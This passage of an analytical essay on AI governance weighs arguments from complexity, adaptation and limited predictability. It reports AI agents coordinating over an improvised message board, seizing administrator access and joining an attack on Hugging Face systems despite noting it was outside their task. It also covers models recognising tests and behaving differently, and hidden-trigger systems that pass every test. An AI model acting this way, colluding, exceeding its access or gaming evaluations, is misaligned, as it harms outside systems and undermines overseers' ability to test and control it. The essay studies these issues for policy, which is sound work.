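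The agents also developed conventions, far more elaborate than those of Ashery's populations. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files. One agent set up a mailbox that nobody used. Hours later another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, and others took it up. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

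On 11 July an agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, where many agents hoped to learn more about the scoring. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, and about 700 joined in all. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it did, but such reservations very rarely changed anything.

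The sudden rise looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, but there may be a simpler explanation: near-identical agents with the same problem may respond in the same way to the same news, without counting how many others have joined. Genetically identical bees similarly all start huddling at one temperature. METR classified the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or strengthen the group. (An agent could have several reasons.) Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment in which agents learn of the opportunity but not that others have joined.

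METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, though it says it is hard to be sure without further experiments. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The message counts are more reliable than the account of what the agents were thinking, because they come from a copy of the board itself.

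### A gap in testing or a failure of isolation?

The incident can be read as confirming premise 2. ExploitGym scores one agent on one task, so its scores can't measure recruiting, delegating or volunteering, which all require more than one agent. Pooling information about the scoring, in particular, depended on some agents still running after others had finished. On this reading, OpenAI could have tested every agent thoroughly in isolation and still have been surprised.

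The incident can also be seen as an ordinary engineering failure to keep the agents apart. The agents first made requests of one another in May, when they all used the same login for the shared store. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who investigated also found the board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic made the store unusable, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

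The engineering reading is right that isolating the agents would have prevented the attack. Agents caught exchanging messages in June should not have been able to do so in July, and reaching that conclusion requires no theory of emergence. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the assumption that agents were isolated also made it reasonable to test them one at a time, and the test scores could not show that this assumption had failed. Isolation is a suitable remedy in a laboratory, but not for a firm that deploys agents to deal with other agents.

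Better tests of single agents would have revealed part of the danger. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that models had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run behind the research model, the more serious cases rose sharply. Agents were also more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to reason. A tester could have given one agent an impossible task, planted a few messages in the store, and recorded whether the agent replied. This resembles giving one of Ashery's copies an invented history, because the single agent has the tendency but shows it only when other agents appear to be present. Such a test would probably have predicted that agents would join the board, but it is much less likely to have predicted the recruiters or the days of work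 on a check that did not exist.

Test results, whether for one agent or a group, also depend on the conditions the model runs under. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's commercial products. That is reassuring about those products, but it also means that a group that behaves well under one set of instructions may not under another.

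OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. None of these conditions is unusual by itself. OpenAI says that it is difficult to ensure that every training problem can be solved as intended, and that persistence is valuable. METR heard from several researchers that the models involved had tended to build improvised message boards since May, and it notes reports of such boards among other companies' agents. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (training models to act as intended) as of security. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot.

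The incident supports a moderate version of premise 2 of the complexity argument. Developers should test agents in groups as well as alone, and should keep checking that agents meant to be separate really are. A plan can include both. The incident is also a problem for those who want to replace planning with learning from experience, because the evidence arrived in time to act on. The board was first seen about six weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI resumed the tests.

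### A whole society

The largest group in the complexity argument is a society, which nobody can test in advance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the systems they depend on, such as the economy and the state, without an AI system seizing power or a sudden technical advance. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, as when a firm replaces an employee with cheaper software or a ministry lets an AI system prepare its decisions. But firms and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that reason weakens as AI supplies more of what they need. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe.

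*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) charts a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who cannot afford basic needs. It classes this risk as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents involved and no single one causing a defining event. Testing a model before release would not show whether this will happen, because it could happen without any model misbehaving. Much of the work of managing the risk would therefore come after release, in controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The paper argues for this path but does not measure it, and it calls for more research and data collection.

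*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who lose their incomes buy less, which could reduce the money available for AI, and they can still vote, strike and sue while they have influence left. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if these reactions are too weak or too late. Threshold models apply to protest, and Granovetter's two crowds show that widespread discontent can lead to mass action or to almost none. Nobody has measured which crowd a society losing its jobs to AI would resemble.

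Kulveit and colleagues still want governments to anticipate the risk and moderate the growth of AI's influence, through international coordination and comprehensive regulation. To follow that advice, officials would have to judge years ahead where a slow process is going, but according to premise 4 they cannot forecast particular outcomes that far ahead.

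## Adaptation: how people and AI systems respond to the rules set for them

Hardly anyone disputes premise 3, that those subject to controls adapt to them, as taxpayers, drivers and traders do. People disagree about how often this makes the plan fail, and the evidence on AI rules covers only a few years.

### Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and performative prediction

Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975. Central banks in several countries had targeted a monetary measure that moved with inflation, and in most cases the measure then stopped moving with inflation, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). AI benchmarks have the same weakness. A developer can raise a score by training on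 data that include the test questions, or by publishing only the best results. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that the score then increasingly measures the effort that went into raising it.

A measure can also fail without anybody adapting to it, so a benchmark that has stopped working is not proof that anyone gamed it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail, and only one requires another party with its own aims. First, selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and vary equally along a bell curve, a system that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. Second, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases may not hold for extreme ones. Third, the regulator's own action can break the relationship,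 as when rows of windmills slow the wind that the builders measured before choosing the site. The fourth involves adaptation, as in the story, possibly a legend, that people in India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the simplifying assumption that the errors are independent of the goal and found that the nature of the effect doesn't change as long as extreme values of both the errors and the goal are rare. So a regulator may do better with a measure that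 is usually a little wrong than with one that is usually exact but occasionally far off.

The Lucas critique applies to policies whether or not they set a target. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical models of the economy can't predict the effects of a new policy, because their numbers reflect decisions people made under the old one. In one of his examples, a seller whose price goes up can't tell whether customers want more of her product or all prices are rising. She assumes a bit of both and produces more, so inflation and output rise together in the data. But if the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to its usual path.

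Lucas argued that economists have some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a stable rule that everyone understands, because people build it into their decisions. If the government makes a series of unannounced changes instead, economists have very little basis for a forecast. Adaptive governance may therefore make responses harder to predict if officials keep revising a rule, though revisions that follow a published criterion would be less of a problem.

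In performative prediction, a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. This happens without anyone gaming a measure or the bank changing its policy.

A regulator who licenses AI products by a safety test could face all of these problems. Developers may train their products to pass the test without making them safer, which is Goodhart's law. The regulator may estimate how many products firms will submit using data from before licensing began, even though licensing can change how many they submit, which is the Lucas critique. And a published forecast that a product will cause accidents may drive away its careful users, while the reckless users who remain cause the accidents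 it predicted.

### How strong a response has to be

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this kind of loop settles down. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result once people act on its predictions. A forecaster who keeps retraining chooses, in each round, the settings with the smallest expected error on the data that the last settings produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ(t)).

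Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for error. The result depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, is an upper limit on how far the data shift when the settings change by one unit. (The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves.) The strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the penalty curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the penalty changes as the settings or the data change.

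If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable point, where the settings are the best ones for the data they produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the theorem in a form that also limits the remaining distance to that point after t rounds to at most (εβ/γ)^t times the original distance. The ratio matters because a small shift in the data can move the best settings a long way when the penalty is shallow, but not when it is sharply curved.

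Suppose an agency forecasts how many AI incidents it will record next month and hires investigators to match. It hears of ten incidents whatever it does, and for every incident in the forecast the investigators turn up another e. If the penalty is the square of the error, the agency's best new forecast is the average outcome that its last forecast produced:

θ(t+1) = 10 + e × θ(t).

With a squared penalty, γ and β are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the agency needs e to be below 1. If e is 0.5 and the first forecast is 10, the next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20. A forecast of 20 brings in ten incidents on top of the original ten, so it is exactly right. If e is 1.2, the forecasts run 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.68, pass 300 at the eleventh forecast and keep growing. In practice, they grow until the agency runs out of money or incidents.

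People adapt in both cases, but only the stronger response prevents the agency from achieving its aim. Premise 3 therefore depends on how strongly people respond, which can be estimated. A regulator can get an idea of which case applies by changing a rule slightly and seeing how much behaviour changes.

Under the theorem, retraining can fail once ε reaches γ/β, but it doesn't have to. Below γ/β it converges, but not necessarily on a good setting. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for part of that range, retraining converges on the worst of all the available settings. A regulator who sees that firms have stopped reacting to a rule therefore can't conclude that the rule works.

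The theorem also assumes that the response to a model stays fixed, so the same model would produce the same data whenever somebody used it. Firms that find a new loophole every year violate this assumption, and a complexity writer could fairly object that the mathematics leaves out the kind of adaptation at issue. The paper's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it combines real credit records with simulated borrowers.

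### What firms have done under AI rules

Hugo Paz argues forcefully for premise 3 in a December 2025 working paper, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. He argues that rules that sort AI systems by risk push harm into places where monitoring is weaker, and that firms learn to satisfy the categories without reducing the harm. In his main illustration, a regulator classes AI hiring tools as high-risk and requires bias audits, documentation and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting one system into a filter, a recommender and a human review, each below the high-risk threshold. Auditors then check the parts separately, although the discrimination comes from their combination. Smaller firms can't afford the compliance work and leave the market to the large ones.

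Paz calls this scenario illustrative, and the paper contains no data. He says the pattern recurs wherever such rules meet complex systems, but gives no example. His references support the general theory and identify the frameworks he criticises. The scenario also depends on how a rule classifies systems. The EU's AI Act does so by intended purpose, so a filter meant for sorting job applicants would not obviously escape the rule just because it was one of several parts. Paz adds that compliance figures would not reveal the failure, but researchers could still look for it by comparing the results of firms' whole hiring process before and after the rule.

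Researchers have measured part of the response to New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must publish an audit by an outside auditor. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest rate for any category. If a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

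Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices about their use of the tools. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected the 44 public audits they knew of up to November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent used such tools.

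Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law on AI hiring tools covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. A firm without an audit may therefore have no such tool, have judged itself exempt, or be ignoring the law. Some employers stopped using the tools even though the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

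This supports Paz insofar as it shows that firms can operate under a rule while doing little of what it was meant to make them do. But he predicted high compliance on paper, and in New York there was little compliance even on paper. The counts also don't show that harm moved elsewhere, which someone could learn only by following the applicants at firms that dropped the tools. And we don't need a theory of complex systems to foresee that firms will read a law narrowly if they decide for themselves whether it covers them and nobody checks.

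Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found something closer to compliance on paper when they searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the AI Act. They searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Their data ran to September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Just over 1,500 items mentioned the Act. The mentions in descriptions were mainly claims of compliance or statements about who was responsible for it, such as whoever used the model next, with less detail on how anyone had complied. Some were claims that the Act did not apply because the model was not a general-purpose one.

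However, developers can comply with a law without naming it, and the Act exempts free open-source models from much of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk. A search of what developers write also can't detect changes in how they build their models.

Compute thresholds look easier to avoid. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds count only training and not inference, the computation a model does when somebody uses it. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier capabilities from below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model, or let a model compute for longer on each answer.

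There seems to be no public evidence that a firm has used any of these four techniques to stay below a threshold. All four can also save money or improve results, so their use is only weak evidence of that motive. A cluster of models just under 10^25 would be better evidence, since developers have no obvious engineering reason to stop there.

### Models that recognise a test

AI systems also respond to controls. The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. A model with fixed settings can't learn from a new rule, but it can recognise a situation and behave differently in it. Training can strengthen this habit if developers reward good behaviour on tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test earns the same reward as one that always behaves well.

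Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of a model recognising tests became more frequent during an experimental training run. Anthropic saw the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Counting remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning make such remarks less than 1 per cent of the time.

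Li and colleagues tested whether 12 AI models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange was meant to get a task done or to measure performance. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families tested, and among Anthropic's models the score rose from 0.76 to 0.89. Developers have released stronger models since the study.

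A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They also assume that the models answered honestly. Their transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The model that wrote a conversation also affected the verdicts, accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation in verdicts on real conversations in one trial.

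Li and colleagues cite separate evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. When researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signals of being in a test, its safety-relevant behaviour changed. A model may behave better because it detects that it is being assessed, or worse because it treats actions in a simulation as having no real consequences.

A tester can respond by measuring how easily models recognise a test and making it more realistic. Li and colleagues want developers to report this measurement alongside test results, which seems right because developers' safety frameworks rely on those results. But each new generation of models may recognise tests that the previous one did not. The response would then change from round to round, which the convergence theorem does not allow for. Premise 3 has better support here than in the evidence about firms.

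### Rules that allow for the response

Economists' standard reply to premise 3 is that a good rule anticipates how people will respond. In incentive design, the rule maker sets incentives so that people who pursue their own interests do what the rule maker wants.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which knowing how the outcome responds to a forecast works better than retraining. The outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is ½ or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. A forecaster who retrains on each outcome swings between 1 and 0 forever and is as wrong as possible every time. A forecaster who knows the response can keep announcing ½, which is the best available choice. A firm's behaviour might change just as abruptly at a compute threshold. In such a case a fixed plan does better than constant revision, provided the planner knows how people will react.

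Road tolls are a documented success. A city that adds 1 per cent to its highways each time traffic grows by 1 per cent is in much the same position as the agency that forecasts incidents. In the comparison of cities mentioned earlier, cities without tolls saw travel grow faster than their highways, so a city following this plan would never catch up. Where every highway had tolls, travel grew much more slowly than the highways, so the additions would shrink towards zero. Drivers still adapt, but too little to stop the city from catching up. Some of the difference may come from other features of the cities that chose tolls.

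Some AI rules already allow for the ways firms may adapt to them. The EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations, so a developer gains less by staying just below that threshold. New York could take the decision about coverage away from employers. But the drafters of AI rules mostly have to guess how firms will react, while road planners can use measurements from many cities. A toll gantry counts every car, whether or not the driver has noticed it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is monitoring its real use, which avoids artificial tests that the model could recognise but catches bad behaviour only after it has begun.

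## Limited predictability: which AI developments can be forecast

Premise 4 is that nobody can forecast particular outcomes more than a short way ahead. A regulator needs to know why a forecast is likely to fail, because better data helps with some causes of failure but hardly at all with others. A forecast may fail because small errors grow, early chance events determine the outcome, rare extremes make up most of the total, or forecasters don't know what could happen.

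### Four ways for a forecast to fail

Suppose a measurement is off by one millionth and the error doubles at each step. After 20 steps the error has grown 2^20 times, or slightly more than a million, so it is as large as the thing measured. A forecaster who measures a thousand times more accurately starts with an error of one billionth, which reaches full size after about 30 steps. All that extra accuracy has bought her ten steps. In general, the number of useful steps is

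n = log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error).

Averages can stay predictable even when individual outcomes don't. For example, suppose you repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time. Two starting numbers that differ by a millionth give unrelated results after about 20 steps, but for almost every starting number, half the results fall below 0.5 in the long run. A complexity writer who cites error doubling as an argument against planning would have to identify which error doubles and how long a step takes. If a step takes a day, forecasts fail within a month, but if it takes a year, a regulator has plenty of time.

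When chance events decide the outcome early, even a perfect measurement at the start does not make it predictable. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until they have made 98 draws. The urn now holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. The share of red settles as the urn fills, but nobody could have predicted its final value at the start.

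*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) looked for this effect among people. The researchers' website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that the same market could develop eight times. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

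In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Ranking the songs by popularity increased both effects. Popularity in the independent group, which the researchers used as a measure of quality, partly predicted success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Since the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable listeners, knowing more about either would not have removed the uncertainty. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants. Researchers showed people an inverted popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

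A record company could have predicted that a few songs would get a large share of the downloads, but not which ones. It could also have made the result more predictable by hiding the download counts. If AI products spread the same way, officials can expect a few to dominate but can't predict which ones. Salganik and colleagues think social influence is far stronger in real cultural markets than in their experiment, though a firm buying software presumably evaluates it more carefully than a teenager evaluates a free song.

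Forecasts can also fail because short records often miss rare, extreme incidents. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 AI incidents cost $100 and the other costs $1 million, so the average is about $1,100. An official with records of 200 incidents has an 82 per cent chance of having seen no expensive ones, in which case she would estimate the average at $100. Longer records would correct her estimate, but she may not have time to collect them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests, where a score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed.

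Under deep uncertainty, forecasters can't list the possible outcomes, as they could list the songs in the Music Lab, so they can't assign probabilities to them. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, a briefing for policymakers, compares people who test AI models to children on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. After ChatGPT's release, two researchers found that it defined the word "distribute" when they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". It is hard to imagine a test plan that would have included that request. Officials can keep money and staff in reserve for such surprises, but they can't design specific controls for them.

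### What follows a smooth curve

The most regular quantity in AI is training loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the formula that developers most often use:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β.

N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, D is the amount of training data, and e is the loss that remains however large both become. Developers estimate the other numbers from smaller models. If α is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in N halves the second term. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

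Regulators care about what a model can do, and broad measures of ability have also risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and a later update, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also combines benchmarks, because any single one is too hard for weak models or too easy for strong ones. On its scale, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper extends this trend to forecast another 1.8 units in three years, but calls the forecast naive because growth in computing power might slow. The trend may also have changed already, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work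 through a problem before answering.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the high scores that developers can reach with a given amount of training computation. They fitted curves to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that fell within the predicted limit was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, however, the limit kept rising, so the same amount of computation could produce higher scores each year. A compute threshold chosen to catch models with a certain level of mathematical ability would therefore have become too high.

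Performance on particular tasks is much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that most of the tasks examined had no predictable curve. Some scores rose and then fell, some followed no trend, and some suddenly jumped. A curve that worked in one experimental set-up could also fail in another. Better techniques might solve part of this problem, according to the paper. For now, a planner has to check each task separately before relying on a curve.

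### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks at which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did well. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among their examples. Deep Ganguli and colleagues pointed out the same year that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

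Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, only 0.1 per cent of its answers are correct. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit, 11 per cent of its answers are correct; at 90 per cent, 35 per cent are; and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent are. Someone who sees only the final scores will think the ability appeared suddenly.

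I think this reply is right about measurement but less reassuring about safety. A ten-step attack on a computer system may succeed only if all ten steps do, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters. The smooth score still gives early warning if someone measures the steps separately and knows how many the attack needs.

The dispute over sudden jumps in ability was still unsettled in 2026. Choosing a better measure removes some jumps, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still describes forecasts for particular tasks as difficult even with carefully built measures. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found another reason for jumps in experiments on small language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size with different random starting values. Overall loss fell smoothly during training, but some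 abilities appeared abruptly and at random, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task required. The paper builds on an earlier finding that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail at it completely, depending on their starting values, and that larger models are more likely to succeed. A forecaster could therefore estimate what share of training runs will produce an ability without knowing whether the next run will.

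Examining a model's internal components during training may give some warning of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of publicly available models as they learned to continue a repeated sequence. A component that attends to the previous word grew stronger one checkpoint before the ability appeared. This order held in all seven public sets of models, from three model families. The result is promising, but the researchers already knew which ability would appear and which component to watch. The main set of models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have. To forecast an ability such as deceiving an auditor, a regulator would need an equally reliable precursor and would have to know to look for it.

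### How forecasts have fared

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent in March 2026. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* a score of 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. At its usual rate, Epoch's index would have risen by only about 7 points in those six months. Someone who had forecast the index exactly would still have had no good way to foresee the change in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

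Expert forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and skilled forecasters, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Because the error usually runs in one direction, planners can compensate by preparing earlier than the forecasts suggest, though it is harder to say how much earlier. Benchmark scores also don't measure effects on jobs or public safety.

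AI models seem to have particular trouble predicting whether and when something will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances that took place after their training data ended. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right mechanism from four options 79.2 per cent of the time. But the leading models correctly predicted whether a proposed advance would happen only 43.5 to 52.6 per cent of the time, less than the 57 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no". They were also poor at predicting dates. The results suggest that a plausible account of how something could happen is a poor guide to whether it will. Stronger models have come out since, so the figures may already be too pessimistic.

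### Predicting groups of agents

Premise 2 would matter less to planners if they could predict how a group of agents will perform from properties they can measure beforehand. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups organised in four ways, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In the first, the agents worked separately; in the second, a coordinator assigned tasks and checked the results; in the third, the agents talked directly to one another; and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents. The study tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, using models from three companies.

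Groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, groups with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning game about crafting objects, agents working separately scored 70 per cent lower than a single agent. The study's complexity ratings for the two tasks were almost identical, at 0.407 and 0.419, but only the financial analysis could be divided. One agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news. In the game, each action depends on the last, and agents spent their budget giving one another unnecessary jobs.

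Kim and colleagues then tried to predict the scores. Their full formula explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores across configurations it had not been fitted to. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 per cent. Measuring how the agents coordinated, the part closest to the complexity argument, therefore improved the prediction very little.

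The formula was much better at ranking arrangements, picking the best one for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing. A rule that used ability alone managed 54 per cent, and guessing would manage 20. Predicting actual scores on a new kind of task remained difficult. In one fairly robust pattern, extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that other studies also find that gains level off or reverse as developers add agents.

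This is useful to a firm deciding how to organise its agents. It is less useful to a regulator, who would need to predict damage, because Kim and colleagues measured success at assigned tasks. Their largest groups also had only nine agents, while about 1,200 used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Nobody had told those agents to cooperate, so there was no chosen arrangement to enter into the formula.

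### Does any number of safety tests prove anything?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the far stronger claim that he has proved safety tests can never reliably establish alignment. A language model could face an unlimited number of situations, but researchers can observe it in only a few, and many different rules would explain what they see. One such rule is "tell humans the truth". Another is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Both rules produce the same answers until then. That date has passed, but a later date would serve the same purpose.

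He is right up to this point, and formal results support this. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a theorem that for any finite set of tests, some possible system passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input. The proof constructs a system with a hidden trigger outside the test set. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews similar proofs that finite observations generally can't certify a system for unlimited use. He adds that these results concern the worst case, and that narrow goals may be achievable under restricted conditions.

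Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because for every aligned rule there are infinitely more misaligned ones that fit the same evidence. This doesn't follow, because the number of conceivable rules doesn't determine how probable each one is. Philosophers know this as a problem for all reasoning from experience. For example, countless rules fit everything known about a bridge and predict that it will collapse next week, but that doesn't make a collapse probable. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that catastrophic goals can exist even under strong guarantees, but states that judging how likely they are would require assumptions about which goals training tends to produce.

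Training clearly does not pick rules at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay against a similar argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs (counting from 0000). Almost every possible rule that fits those 992 answers is wrong on most other pairs, so if training chose among the rules at random, the network would almost certainly have failed on new sums. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and do no better than chance elsewhere, but ordinary training does not produce them.

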